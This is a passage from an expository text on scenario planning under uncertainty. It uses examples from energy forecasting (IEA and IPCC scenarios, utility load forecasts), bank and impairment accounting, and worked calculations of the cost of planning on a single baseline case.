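| Edition | Policies already in place | Policies governments have announced | Worked back from a climate or development goal |
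|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Reference | None | 450 |
| 2010 | Current Policies | New Policies | 450 |
| 2019 | Current Policies | Stated Policies | Sustainable Development |
| 2021 | None | Stated Policies, Announced Pledges | Sustainable Development, Net Zero Emissions by 2050 |
| 2025 | Current Policies | Stated Policies | Net Zero Emissions by 2050 |

Calling a scenario "reference" encourages readers to measure the others against it, but the IEA's reference scenario assumed that governments would adopt no new policies for decades. In 2010 the agency made the New Policies Scenario its central case. It renamed that scenario Stated Policies in 2019 to make clear that it covered only what governments had already said they would do.

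In 2020 the IEA dropped its Current Policies scenario. Stated Policies, which had been the middle of three main scenarios, became the one with the least change, so readers who wanted a business-as-usual projection used it. After the US energy secretary threatened to withdraw the US from the agency unless it changed its approach, the IEA brought Current Policies back in 2025, which put Stated Policies in the middle again.

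The choice between Stated Policies and Current Policies makes a large difference to an oil company. In the 2025 edition, world oil demand levels off at about 102 million barrels a day around 2030 under Stated Policies, but keeps growing under Current Policies, to about 113 million in 2050. Someone who wants to know where the world is heading could reasonably pick either one, because "current" and "stated" both sound as if they describe what governments are doing now. Current Policies is also based on a slower spread of new energy technologies, so a reader who goes by the names will wrongly attribute the whole gap to policy. A name such as "Existing Laws, Slow Technology" would be clumsier but show more of what the modelers assumed.

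### Whether to attach probabilities

Probabilities are useful when an option does well in one scenario and badly in another. The ferry company can't compare buying a boat with chartering one unless it has some idea of how likely a long delay to the bridge is. Accounting rules also require some organizations to weight scenarios by probability.

If planners give no probabilities, readers often supply their own, and the easiest method is to treat all the scenarios as equally likely. That would give each of the ferry company's three scenarios a one-in-three chance, whereas the analyst's figures suggest about 45% for a bridge within five years, 25% for one in years six to eight and 30% for anything later. Suppose the planners then split "Stalled" into two scenarios, one with a court case and the other with a bankrupt contractor. A reader who uses equal weights would raise the chance of a long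 delay from 33% to 50%, although nobody has learned anything new about the bridge.

Organizations also have good reasons to leave probabilities out. A detailed scenario will almost certainly not happen exactly as written, so a percentage makes sense only for the range of futures the scenario represents. Readers may also plan for the scenario with the highest probability, even when that probability is well under 50%.

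The process of estimating scenarios' probabilities can distort the estimates. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on a project of almost 20 years in which experts, typically with a doctorate and 12 years' experience, forecast political and economic events. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* describes an exercise in which Tetlock asked some of these experts whether Canada would break up, then asked again with the possible outcomes divided into many detailed combinations of election results, referendum results and economic conditions.

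The experts' first probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. Their probabilities for the detailed scenarios added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the "foxes", Tetlock's name for forecasters who draw on many ideas. Foxes were normally more accurate than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere.

Scaling the probabilities so that they total 100% does not remove the distortion. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that Canada breaks up. After going through the detailed scenarios, they assign probabilities that total 40% for the ways it could break up and 118% for the ways it could stay together. Dividing both totals by 1.58 gives a 25% chance of a breakup, two and a half times the original estimate. Collins reports that after such an adjustment the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

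The economics site Econlib (2006) adds that the exercise raised people's estimates for events that did not happen, and that foxes working in their own specialty were the most affected. The events Tetlock chose may explain part of this, since an exercise that makes people take drastic change more seriously will reduce accuracy when little changes and might improve it when something does. Still, this finding is a strong reason to estimate the probabilities of the broad outcomes before anyone writes the stories.

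Climate researchers argued publicly over whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. The IPCC gave its 2000 scenarios no probabilities and presented them all as equally valid. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *What Is 'Dangerous' Climate Change?* (2001). He argued that policymakers need to know how likely severe warming is before they can decide how much to spend on avoiding it. He added that if experts would not estimate this, users would make their own estimates with less knowledge.

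Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakićenović, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied the same year in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate*. They argued that the kind of probability used in the natural sciences, which can rest on repeated measurements, does not apply to how societies develop. Emissions in 2100 depend on choices people have not yet made, some of which will be responses to the scenarios.

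Schneider's prediction soon came true. In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, Wigley and Raper (2001) treated the IPCC's emissions scenarios as equally likely and, on that basis, estimated a 90% chance that the world would warm by between 1.7 and 4.9°C from 1990 to 2100 without climate policy.

Grübler and Nakićenović had a good argument against giving each scenario a single probability, especially when the reader is a government whose own policy will help decide the outcome. Planners can partly answer it by stating probabilities that assume a particular policy, such as the chance of very high emissions if governments adopt no new measures. The argument is also much weaker against a rough statement that one scenario is far less likely than another, which the next set of climate scenarios also lacked.

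### How an extreme scenario became "business as usual"

The IPCC's 2013–2014 assessment used four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), which gave climate models a wide range of greenhouse gas levels. They were named RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, after the extra heating of the planet in 2100, in watts per square meter. The set had an even number of scenarios, neutral names and no official favorite.

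RCP8.5, the highest pathway, assumed a large population, slow technical progress, heavy coal use and no climate policy. Its developers took it from the upper end of the published scenarios without such policy. Many researchers nevertheless called it "business as usual" because it showed what could happen if governments did nothing about the climate. It was also convenient for modelers because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. Studies often compared RCP8.5 with a low pathway and presented the difference as the benefit of climate policy.

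Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters (2020) objected to this in *Emissions – the 'Business as Usual' Story Is Misleading*. RCP8.5 would require coal use to increase about fivefold by the end of the century and leads to nearly 5°C of warming. They estimated around 3°C under the policies of the time. They wanted researchers to stop presenting the pathway as the most likely outcome, but to keep using it to study extreme risks. Like Schneider, they also wanted scenario developers to say how likely their scenarios were.

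Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 Tracks Cumulative CO2 Emissions*. They calculated that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway, and argued that it was still the best match up to the middle of the century under existing and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on emissions from land use, and that the IEA's projections for fossil fuels were well below RCP8.5. Hausfather and Peters have the stronger case on where emissions are heading. The four pathways were still close together in 2020, so a close match up to then is weak evidence about the rest of the century. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy's claim is more reasonable for a planner looking only 20 or 30 years ahead, because the pathways produce similar warming over that period.

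In this case researchers favored RCP8.5, an extreme scenario that was neither the middle one nor the most likely. It was described with a phrase that made it sound normal, and the set included nothing to correct that impression. RCP8.5 could be a sensible choice, whatever it was called, for an engineer testing whether a dam would survive the worst plausible flood, but an economist who started from it to estimate how much a climate policy will achieve would exaggerate the benefit.

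In its next assessment, in 2021, the IPCC used five main scenarios and again assigned no probabilities, but it noted that the likelihood of emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5, was considered low. With five scenarios, the set has a middle one, SSP2-4.5, which belongs to a storyline called "Middle of the Road".

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren and colleagues, 2026) describes the seven scenarios that climate modeling groups are now adopting for their next round of coordinated simulations. They have plain names such as High, Medium and Very Low. The highest has lower emissions than SSP5-8.5, which the designers judge to have become implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, the growth of climate policy and recent emissions. The designers made this judgment about likelihood without assigning percentages to the scenarios.

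The new names make it harder to mistake the High scenario for business as usual. The Medium scenario is now the obvious one to treat that way, since its designers based it on current policies and gave it a name that suggests the middle of the set. It is probably a better guide to where emissions are heading than RCP8.5 was, but a city that designs its flood defenses for the Medium scenario alone would still be planning for one future.

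## Turning scenarios into budgets and accounts

An organization can keep several scenarios in its strategy papers for years without having to choose between them. It usually has to choose when it prepares a capital budget, the list of large investments it intends to pay for.

### From the scenario set to the board paper

At the ferry company, the process starts when the finance director sends every department the planning baseline, in which the bridge opens at the end of year six.

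The technical manager then works out whether a new boat is worth buying. The usual method is net present value, which adds up the money an investment will bring in, counts later income for less because the company has to wait for it, and subtracts the cost. Suppose the boat costs $10 million now, enters service in two years, earns $3 million a year until the bridge opens and then sells for $6 million. The alternative is to charter a boat from the same date. This would earn only $0.5 million a year, but the company could hand the boat back when the bridge opens. At a discount rate of 8%, the net present values in millions of dollars are:

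| Bridge opens at the end of | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | −1.0 | +2.3 | +9.6 |
| Charter | +0.8 | +1.4 | +2.9 |

The appraisal form has space only for the year-six column, where buying the boat comes out ahead. Nobody reading the form would know that, by the analyst's figures, there is a 35% chance that the bridge opens in year three or four and the boat loses money. Buying may well still be the right decision, since the company makes so much more if the bridge is late. Schoemaker and Phadnis warn that flexible strategies often look worse on net present value at first, so managers may reject them in favor of rigid ones that assume a single future.

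Once the directors approve the boat, its expected earnings go into the technical manager's targets. If her bonus depends on this year's profit, she has a reason not to buy spare engines for the "Stalled" scenario, because they would reduce that profit and someone else might have her job by the time they proved useful. The board then receives a short paper asking it to approve the whole budget. The opening date appears, if at all, in a list of assumptions at the back.

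Some published methods make the choice of one scenario an explicit step. In a procedure that Jain described in 1986, planners write several scenarios, select the most likely one with management's support and prepare a forecast from it. When the American oil company Atlantic Richfield studied oil prices in the 1980s, its planners instead made a separate forecast for each scenario and compared the risks and opportunities with what the company already believed, according to a 1985 account by Jones. This method takes more work, but managers still have figures for each scenario when they start to discuss investments.

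### Uncertainty absorption

James March and Herbert Simon described a more general reason why doubts disappear before they reach the board. In *Organizations* (1958), they used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when people draw conclusions from evidence and pass on only the conclusions. Recipients can decide whether to trust the sender, but they can rarely check the reasoning.

At the ferry company, the analyst starts with a table of seven possible opening years for the bridge. He tells the planning manager that the bridge will probably take about six years but could take much longer. The planning manager tells the finance director "year six". The finance director writes to the bank that the company will have repaid its loan before the bridge opens. Each summary is reasonable, but the last one no longer shows that the opening year is uncertain.

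March and Simon saw practical reasons for this. An organization can't send all its raw information to everyone, and people who looked at the same evidence separately might draw different conclusions. When several departments have to act on the same premise, March and Simon expected the organization to have one office draw the conclusion and to treat the result as official. For example, the factory and the purchasing department both depend on the sales forecast. Whoever makes the official estimate gains influence over everyone who uses it.

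Schoemaker and Phadnis know at first hand of two cases in which scenarios failed at different points in an organization. In one, senior managers at a major US transportation company developed scenarios for electric trucks and had lively discussions about them, but were reluctant to present them formally to the top executives. One senior engineer explained that the group had learned to argue from evidence and data, and that the scenarios "may come across as fiction rather than solid future planning."

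Uncertainty absorption is stronger here than at the ferry company, because the executives might not have received even a summary of the doubts. The engineer's worry was also reasonable. People can present a forecast that turns out wrong and still look competent, but they may seem not to have finished the work if they present four futures.

The other organization was a municipal water utility in a large US city. Its planners did hand over their scenarios, which covered future water demand and supply, but most operational managers did not know what to do with them. Ten years later, few people wanted to take part in a new scenario exercise proposed to support the utility's goal of carbon neutrality by 2050. Schoemaker and Phadnis blame a strong operational culture and a lack of connections between the scenarios and the rest of the organization.

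A less cultural explanation is also possible. A manager scheduling pump repairs needs to know which repair to bring forward if demand falls, and she can't learn that from a description of the city in thirty years. It is hard to say which explanation is better, because neither case includes budgets or a count of decisions, and Schoemaker and Phadnis don't name the organizations. They say that scenario planning became established at Shell only after training, coordination and a redesign of the company's whole planning system, which suggests that persuading managers of the value of scenarios isn't enough.

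### How many companies use scenarios

Surveys show that scenario planning was common among large companies by the early 1980s. In the best-known surveys, conducted in 1977 and 1981, Robert Linneman and Harold Klein asked companies in the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US firms, about their planning. About 22% used multiple scenarios in the first survey.

Later writers report different levels of use from the second survey. Phadnis (2017) gives 38%, while others give 46% of the industrial companies on the list, or 51%. According to summaries of the survey, the number of users more than doubled between 1977 and 1981, which fits the two higher figures better than 38%. The writers may have counted different companies. In all versions, use grew quickly after the 1973 oil crisis and was most common in companies with long planning horizons. Among the 100 largest companies, it was above 75%.

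Pentti Malaska found a similar pattern in Europe, in a survey he published in 1985. He sent questionnaires to 1,100 large companies. Of the 166 that replied, 59 (36%) used scenarios, including five of the eight electricity suppliers but only one of the 14 highly diversified companies. The 36% figure could be much too high, because only 15% of the companies replied, and companies that use a method are probably more willing to answer questions about it.

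Harvard Business Review reports that 38% of firms in the consultancy Bain's 1993 survey of management tools used formal scenario and contingency planning, and that use rose abruptly after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and stayed high. A British survey by Hodgkinson and co-authors, published in 2006, asked more narrowly about respondents' most recent strategy workshop, and 28.5% said they had used scenarios there.

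These figures are weak evidence of what companies did with their scenarios. A company that recalculated a budget with a slightly higher oil price could truthfully have said that it used scenarios. Linneman and Klein described what they called "external assumption" scenarios, which are closer to sensitivity analysis, a test of how much a result changes when one figure changes. In a 1985 guide, they recommended broad global scenarios for deciding how to divide a company's resources, but mostly these simpler ones for judging individual projects. If companies followed that advice, they considered a much narrower range of futures when approving a particular refinery than when discussing strategy.

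### Oil companies' price assumptions

Robert Grant's *Strategic Planning in a Turbulent Environment* (2003) describes the planning systems of eight of the world's largest oil companies and how they had changed since the end of the 1970s. Head offices had given up much of their detailed control. They now set demanding performance targets and issued guidelines, including common assumptions about matters such as prices and exchange rates. Business units wrote their own strategies within these limits.

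Grant called this "planned emergence" and found that it helped the companies adapt, but he also found little innovation or analytical sophistication in the planning systems. A business unit could change its strategy quickly when conditions changed, which helps when nobody can predict the oil price. But this flexibility works best for decisions that a company can reverse. An offshore platform takes years to build and decades to pay for, and the engineers can't redesign it when the price falls.

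The long-term price assumption has a large effect on oil projects that run for decades. In the early 2010s, Shell told investors that it tested long-term projects against oil prices of $70 to $110 a barrel. The price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, then fell below $30 in early 2016 and averaged less than $70 in each year from 2015 to 2017. A few years of low prices don't necessarily ruin a project that will produce oil for thirty years, so the range was defensible. But both ends of it assumed fairly expensive oil, so a company that approved a project at both prices still hadn't tested it against cheap oil.

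Changing one price assumption can have a large effect on a company's accounts. In June 2020, BP lowered its assumption for the average price of Brent from 2021 to 2050 from about $70 to about $55 a barrel, citing the pandemic and a faster move to low-carbon energy. It expected to write off between $13 billion and $17.5 billion after tax as a result. In August it announced that it would cut oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. It reduced the planned cut in 2023, after prices had risen sharply, and abandoned it in 2025. An outsider can't tell whether BP had prepared these reversals in advance or replaced one official future with another.

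### Electric utilities' resource plans

US electric utilities provide better evidence, because many have to publish their planning documents. In many states, a utility must regularly file an integrated resource plan, which explains how it will meet demand for electricity over the next ten to twenty years. The utility typically prepares low, medium and high forecasts of demand. Its planners use a computer model to find combinations of power plants, batteries and energy-saving programs that would meet demand at a low cost, and test them under different fuel prices and policies. The utility then names one combination as its preferred portfolio and lists what it will do in the next few years to start building it.

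A utility that picks one preferred portfolio may still be planning for several forecasts, since planners may choose a portfolio that does reasonably well under all of them even if it isn't the cheapest under the medium one. The list of near-term actions is better evidence of whether the utility is planning for more than one forecast, because it shows whether the utility will act differently if load turns out to be low or high.

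*Long Term Load Forecasting Accuracy in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2018) compares forecasts from plans that twelve western US utilities made in the mid-2000s with what happened. Most had overestimated growth in both total consumption and peak demand, largely because they expected more economic growth than occurred. More complex forecasting methods were only mildly associated with accuracy.

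The recession of 2008 and 2009 explains part of the error. Utilities could not fairly be expected to predict it, but a low-load forecast is supposed to cover such a case. More tellingly, the utilities had analyzed the risk of different load growth but had not connected this analysis well to what they did afterward.

In *Exploring the Relationship Between Planning and Procurement in Western U.S. Electric Utilities*, Carvallo, Sanstad and Larsen (2019) followed twelve utilities and similar suppliers from 2003 to 2014. The total capacity they acquired roughly matched their plans, but individual companies often bought different kinds of plants than they had planned. When buying, the companies used only a limited part of the information in their long-term plans and relied heavily on the newest information.

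This finding complicates the case against a single baseline. Even if its written plan has only one portfolio, a utility can correct a bad forecast by checking the latest load figures before signing a contract, as long as it still has time to change the order. The study also gives reason to ask whether the scenarios in the plan are worth the effort if buyers mostly ignore them.

Forecasts have since risen sharply, largely because of data centers. The consultancy Grid Strategies adds up the load forecasts that US utilities and grid operators file each year. In the 2022 filings, the expected increase in national peak demand over five years was about 23 gigawatts. By November 2025 it was 166 gigawatts, with data centers accounting for about 90. Grid Strategies thought the data center figure was probably too high, since market analysts expected around 65 gigawatts. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory,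 where Carvallo and his co-authors worked, estimated in December 2024 that data centers would use between 6.7% and 12% of US electricity by 2028, compared with 4.4% in 2023.

Forecasters have good reason to be uncertain about how much power data centers will need. A developer may ask several utilities for power and build in only one place, so the same data center can appear in several forecasts. Demand also depends on how many chips AI companies will buy. But the 2022 forecasts now look far too low, so utilities don't always overestimate.

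In Texas, the gap between two forecasts of peak electricity demand was almost as large as the state's record peak. In 2025, transmission companies gave the state's grid operator, ERCOT, forecasts that implied a peak of about 218 gigawatts in 2031. ERCOT reduced this to about 145 gigawatts, partly because earlier data centers had used only about half the power they had requested. The record at the time was about 85 gigawatts, so even the lower forecast required a huge amount of construction.

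In 2025, staff at Georgia's utility regulator warned that Georgia Power might build too much capacity if the data centers in its forecast didn't arrive, leaving other customers to pay. The company had asked to add about 10 gigawatts, and the regulator's elected commissioners approved the request that December. The staff and the company disagreed over how much to build before customers had committed, which is a more useful question than which forecast is correct.

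AEP Ohio, a utility that delivers power in central and southern Ohio, found a way to learn more about demand before it built. Under rules that took effect in 2025, large new data centers must pay, for up to twelve years, for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the 17 gigawatts that disappeared may have been real demand from serious developers who left because of the price. But a forecast that included every original request would have been a very poor baseline for a construction program.

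### Two accounting rules

Companies also have to value future outcomes in their accounts. Two international standards set different rules for this, though US companies mostly follow national rules instead.

IAS 36 applies when a company has to test whether an asset, such as a ship or an oil field, is still worth the amount in its accounts. The company compares that amount with the higher of what it could get by selling the asset and what it could get by continuing to use it. To estimate the value of continued use, managers forecast the cash the asset will generate. They have to use reasonable assumptions that represent their best estimate of future economic conditions, and start from the latest approved budgets or forecasts, which should normally cover no more than five years. If the budget is based on one scenario, the accounts are likely to be as well.

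Under the standard, the result should reflect the weighted average of all possible outcomes, even though its phrase "best estimate" sounds like it means the most likely case. Managers can allow for uncertainty either in the cash flows or in the discount rate. An appendix explains both methods and gives an example in which cash flows of 100, 200 and 300 have probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%. The most likely amount is 200, but the expected amount is 220.

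The difference can decide whether a company reports a loss. Suppose one of the ferry company's boats is valued at $7 million in the accounts, earns $1 million a year until the bridge opens and would fetch very little if sold. If the company uses the year-six baseline and ignores discounting, the boat is worth $6 million and the company has to write off $1 million. If it uses the analyst's full table instead, the average opening date is 8.4 years away, so the boat is worth $8.4 million and the company writes off nothing. IAS 36 allows managers to use several scenarios, but a company can also comply by entering one set of cash flows and adjusting the discount rate. The second method is easier, but readers will find it much harder to see which futures the managers had in mind.

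IFRS 9, which took effect in 2018, has a stricter rule for loans. A bank must set aside a provision for the losses it expects, and its estimate has to be unbiased and weighted by probability across a range of possible outcomes. Under the previous standard, banks waited for evidence that a loss had occurred, and many people blamed that standard for provisions that came too late in the 2008 financial crisis. A bank doesn't have to model every possible future, but large banks normally use three to five economic scenarios, with different paths for unemployment, house prices and interest rates.

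The weights vary widely, even among British banks. HSBC's standard weights are 75% for its central scenario, 10% each for an upside and a downside, and 5% for a severe downside. Lloyds Banking Group has given 30% each to its base case, upside and downside, and 10% to a severe downside. NatWest gave its base case 45% at the end of 2023, and Barclays, which uses five scenarios, gave its own about 32%. The banks operate in different markets and define their scenarios differently, so the weights can't be compared directly as views of the economy. Still, a "base case" can be a scenario the bank considers three times as likely as all the others combined, or one it considers no more likely than its upside or downside.

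To see how much the weights matter, suppose the bank would lose £80 million on a set of loans in the upside scenario, £100 million in the base case, £150 million in the downside and £400 million in the severe downside.

| Weights | Upside | Base | Downside | Severe | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC's | 10% | 75% | 10% | 5% | £118 million |
| Lloyds's | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | £139 million |

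With Lloyds's weights, the provision is £39 million more than the base case alone would require. The severe downside adds £30 million, although it has only a 10% weight. The ordinary downside adds £15 million and the upside subtracts £6 million. The other scenarios make a difference here because losses rise much faster in bad times than they fall in good ones. If the upside and downside were the only other scenarios, had the same weight and were equally far from the base case, they would cancel out and the provision would be the same as for the base case alone.

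The effect is noticeable but not enormous. At the end of 2022 and 2023, Lloyds's provisions were several hundred million pounds higher than its base case alone would have required, out of a total of roughly £4 billion to £5 billion. Under IFRS 9, the bad scenarios therefore reduce the bank's reported profit even if the base case comes true, but this doesn't necessarily change how the bank lends. A provision is also a single number, so a manager who sees only the total learns nothing more about the severe downside. Large British banks partly correct this by publishing what the provision would be if each scenario had a weight of 100%.

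### The case for one baseline

The best argument for a single baseline is that an organization has to coordinate people who can't all study the future. If an oil company's exploration unit assumes $90 a barrel and its refining unit assumes $50, the head office can't compare their proposals, and the unit with the more optimistic forecast will get the money. Managers also need targets that their superiors can hold them to, and with several scenarios, a manager who misses a target can almost always find one in which the result would have been acceptable. Grant's findings support this argument to some extent, since the oil companies gave their units more freedom but kept common assumptions and tough targets.

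Banks' experience under IFRS 9 shows that the first half of the argument is wrong, because consistency requires common assumptions but not a single scenario. A bank's economists write the scenarios and set the weights centrally, and every lending unit uses the same ones, so the mortgage department can't choose a milder recession than the credit card department. Using several scenarios also adds less work for banks than it did for Shell's French planners, who found that four scenarios almost quadrupled their workload. Banks can run the same loan models again with different inputs, which is easier for a large set of similar loans than for a refinery, where each scenario may call for a different design.

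The second half of the argument is stronger. Banks still have budgets and profit targets, and supervisors expect the forecasts behind a bank's provisions to be consistent with those it uses for budgeting. A branch manager with four profit targets would have no clear target. IFRS 9 has not replaced ordinary budgets, and it works partly because auditors and supervisors check the results. Few companies have anyone outside management who would notice if managers dropped the alternative scenarios from an investment appraisal.

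Even so, a manager can have one target without the company pretending to know the future. Accountants have long used flexible budgets, in which they recalculate a target afterward using actual sales volumes or prices. If an oil field's budget assumed $70 a barrel and the price rose to $100, its manager can still be judged on costs and output, with no bonus for the price rise. The ferry company could keep year six in its budget, recalculate the technical manager's target when the court rules on the bridge, and exclude the cost of spare engines from her bonus. The board paper for the new boat would still need all three columns of the table, because the directors can't revise their decision to buy the boat after it arrives.

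## Working out what it costs to plan on one case

Planning on one case can cost nothing or a great deal, even when the probabilities are the same. The amount depends mainly on how the cost of preparing for too much compares with the cost of preparing for too little.

Suppose a company is deciding how large a factory to build. Demand will be 50, 100 or 200 units, with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. Each unit sold earns $10, and the company must pay for the capacity before it knows the demand.

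If it builds 100 units of capacity, it has a 30% chance of selling 50 and a 70% chance of selling 100. It therefore sells 85 units on average and earns $850. If capacity costs $4 a unit, that leaves a profit of $450. The same calculation for each size gives:

| Capacity built | Average sales | Expected profit if capacity costs $4 | Expected profit if capacity costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | $300 | $450 |
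| 100 | 85 | $450 | $750 |
| 200 | 105 | $250 | $850 |

When capacity costs $4, the company should build for a demand of 100. That is both the median and the most likely case, so a manager who knew only that scenario would still make the best choice. When capacity costs $1, building for 100 earns $100 less than building for 200.

Each unit of capacity between 50 and 100 has a 70% chance of being used, so it brings in $7 on average. Between 100 and 200, the chance falls to 20% and the average to $2. Building for the median is therefore right only when capacity costs between $2 and $7 a unit. Below $2, the company should build for the highest demand, even though there is an 80% chance that at least half the factory will stand idle.

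### The value of the stochastic solution

Many planners use the mean instead of the median. Birge (1982), in *The value of the stochastic solution in stochastic linear programs*, studied what this costs. The value of the stochastic solution is the gain from choosing the plan that does best over the whole set of scenarios, weighted by probability, instead of the plan that would be best if the mean were certain. ("Stochastic" means involving chance.)

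Mean demand in the factory example is 105. A factory of that size would sell 50, 100 or 105 units, depending on demand, and 86 on average. At a capacity cost of $1 per unit, its expected profit would be $755, compared with $850 for a factory of 200. The $95 difference is the value of the stochastic solution. The manager would also budget for too much profit, $945, by assuming that the company always sells 105 units.

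At a capacity cost of $4, planning for the mean makes only $10 less on average than the best plan. The company still faces just as much uncertainty. If it always knew demand in advance, it would make $6 on every unit customers wanted, or $630 on average, which is $180 more than the best plan makes without that knowledge. In this case, the company should spend its effort on learning more about demand rather than on reworking the plan.

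Toplu-Tutay, Hasenbein and colleagues applied the measure to flood protection for hospitals and nursing homes in Texas. In *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (2026), they modeled 27 storms, which together flooded 122 of the state's 3,752 facilities. They compared a plan based on all 27 storms with one based on the average flood depth at each building. Planning on the average raised the expected loss from a storm by about $210 million when the budget for flood walls was $50 million, and by $755 million when the budget was $600 million.

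The second figure is larger because extra money does not reduce the expected loss under the average-depth plan. The published figures imply that this loss is about $766 million whether the budget is $50 million or $600 million. If a nursing home floods to nine feet in one storm out of 27 and stays dry in the rest, its average flood depth is four inches, and a four-inch wall would be almost useless in the one storm that reached it.

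These figures probably overstate what a real agency would lose. Few engineers would build a flood wall to the average depth, and building to a single case such as the worst storm on record would have done much better. The model also assumes none of the buildings already has any flood protection.

The loss can also be small. In *A Two Stage Stochastic Optimization Model for Port Infrastructure Planning* (2022), planning on average demand cost $21 million a year more than planning on ten demand scenarios, out of a total of about $1,225 million. Even a perfect forecast would have saved only another $4 million, which suggests that similar investments worked well at most levels of demand.

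Planners can't always tell from the amount of uncertainty whether the full calculation is worth doing. In *Modular and Mobile Capacity Planning for Hyperconnected Supply Chain Networks* (2026), the gain from using scenarios grew with the length of the plan and the volatility of demand, but Birge and Louveaux (2011) show with small examples that this isn't a general rule. In one, spreading the possible outcomes further apart tripled the loss from planning on the mean. In another, the outcomes were also more spread out than at the start, but the loss disappeared.

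### When to be ready

Similar arithmetic applies when the uncertain quantity is a date. Suppose a city has said it will ban diesel buses from its center, and a bus company needs a charging depot before the ban takes effect. The company's analyst gives these chances:

| Year the ban takes effect | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 5% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 15% | 20% | 10% |
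| Chance of a ban by then | 5% | 15% | 35% | 55% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

The company pays *a* in interest and upkeep for each year the depot is ready too early, and *b* to hire electric buses from a competitor for each year it is late. Let *F* be the chance that the ban has taken effect by the planned date.

Now suppose the company moves the planned date back by a short time. If the ban hasn't taken effect, which has a probability of 1 − *F*, the company saves money at the rate *a*. If it has, the company loses money at the rate *b*. Delay is worthwhile as long as *a*(1 − *F*) is greater than *bF*. The two are equal when

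*F* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

so the company should be ready at the date by which the chance of a ban reaches that level. If early and late years cost the same, this is the median. If a late year costs nine times as much as an early one, it is the 10th percentile.

In the table, the chance of a ban passes 10% in year 4, and the median is year 8. Suppose each year a company is ready early costs it $1 million and each year it is late costs $9 million. A company that is ready in year 4 will be early by 5.9 years and late by 0.1 years on average, at an expected cost of $6.8 million. If it waits until year 8, it will be early by 2.9 years and late by 1.1 on average, at an expected cost of $12.8 million.

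The company can choose year 4 without believing that the ban will come early. By its own figures, there is an 85% chance that the depot will stand unused for at least two years. If each year early cost three times as much as each year late, the same rule would favor a later date, year 15, which is the 75th percentile.

The same rule applies to the factory. A unit of unused capacity costs $1 and a missed sale costs $9 in lost profit, so the company should build for the 90th percentile of demand, which is 200.

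The formula applies to other uncertain dates, including AI timelines, but only if costs build up steadily and the organization has to commit before it learns more. If the city promises three years' notice and the depot takes one year to build, the company can wait for the notice. If the company would lose its license for good by being even a day late, further lateness would add no further loss, so it would have to compare what it saves by each year of delay with the chance of losing the license in that year. The formula gives the date to be ready, so the company has to start earlier by however long the work takes.

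### When nobody trusts the probabilities

All these calculations use estimated probabilities. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019) points out that the probabilities may not even be well defined, because a few scenarios rarely cover every possible future.

Planners often need only a rough probability to make a decision. At a capacity cost of $1, the company should build 200 units rather than 100 if the chance of high demand is above 10%. Managers who disagree about whether that chance is 15% or 40% can still agree to build 200. At a capacity cost of $4, building 100 is best as long as the chance of high demand is below 40% and the chance of low demand is below 60%.

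Dong, Talkington and Xie (2026), in *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty*, tested what happens when the probabilities are wrong. They used a simplified model of the US Mid-Atlantic power grid, where developers had proposed seven large data centers and might build any number of them. One plan strengthened the grid for all seven. Others left out every data center that was less than 30%, 50% or 80% likely to be built. Another weighted every possible combination of data centers by its probability.

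The researchers made each plan with one set of probabilities and tested it against another, in about 157,000 pairings. With lost power counted at $10,000 a megawatt-hour, the weighted plan cost an average of $37 million a year and the plan for all seven cost $44 million. The plans with thresholds cost between $217 million and $701 million.

Wrong probabilities therefore did less damage than leaving projects out. Which case the planners chose also mattered more than their using only one, since the plan for all seven data centers considered a single future too. However, the model treats the data centers as independent, when a fall in demand for AI could lead developers to cancel several at once. The probabilities also stayed between 10% and 80%, so the researchers never tested a plan against a future that its planners had considered almost impossible.

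Planners who don't want to use probabilities can choose a robust method, which aims for acceptable results across all the scenarios. In the most cautious version, they consider only the worst outcome. At a capacity cost of $4, a company doing this would build 50 units, which guarantees a profit of $300 but rules out earning more.

Minimax regret is less extreme. Regret, which Shell's planners also calculated, is a plan's shortfall from the best choice for a scenario. The planner finds the largest regret for each plan and chooses the plan for which it is smallest. For the factory, again with capacity at $4:

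| Capacity built | Regret if demand is 50 | Regret if demand is 100 | Regret if demand is 200 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0 | $300 | $900 | $900 |
| 100 | $200 | $0 | $600 | $600 |
| 200 | $600 | $400 | $0 | $600 |

The method rules out the small factory but leaves the other two tied. If the company can build any size, a factory of 140 units has the smallest maximum regret, $360. By the original probabilities, that factory would earn $370 on average, $80 less than a factory of 100. If capacity costs $1, minimax regret favors 200 among the three sizes, as the probabilities did.

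Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain that public bodies like the method because its clear procedure makes it harder to accuse planners of favoring one firm, and because nobody has to defend a set of probabilities. But Anderson and Zachary also show that a few extreme scenarios usually determine the result. The figure of 140 depends only on the lowest and highest demand, so adding a scenario with a demand of 300, however unlikely, would raise it to 200.

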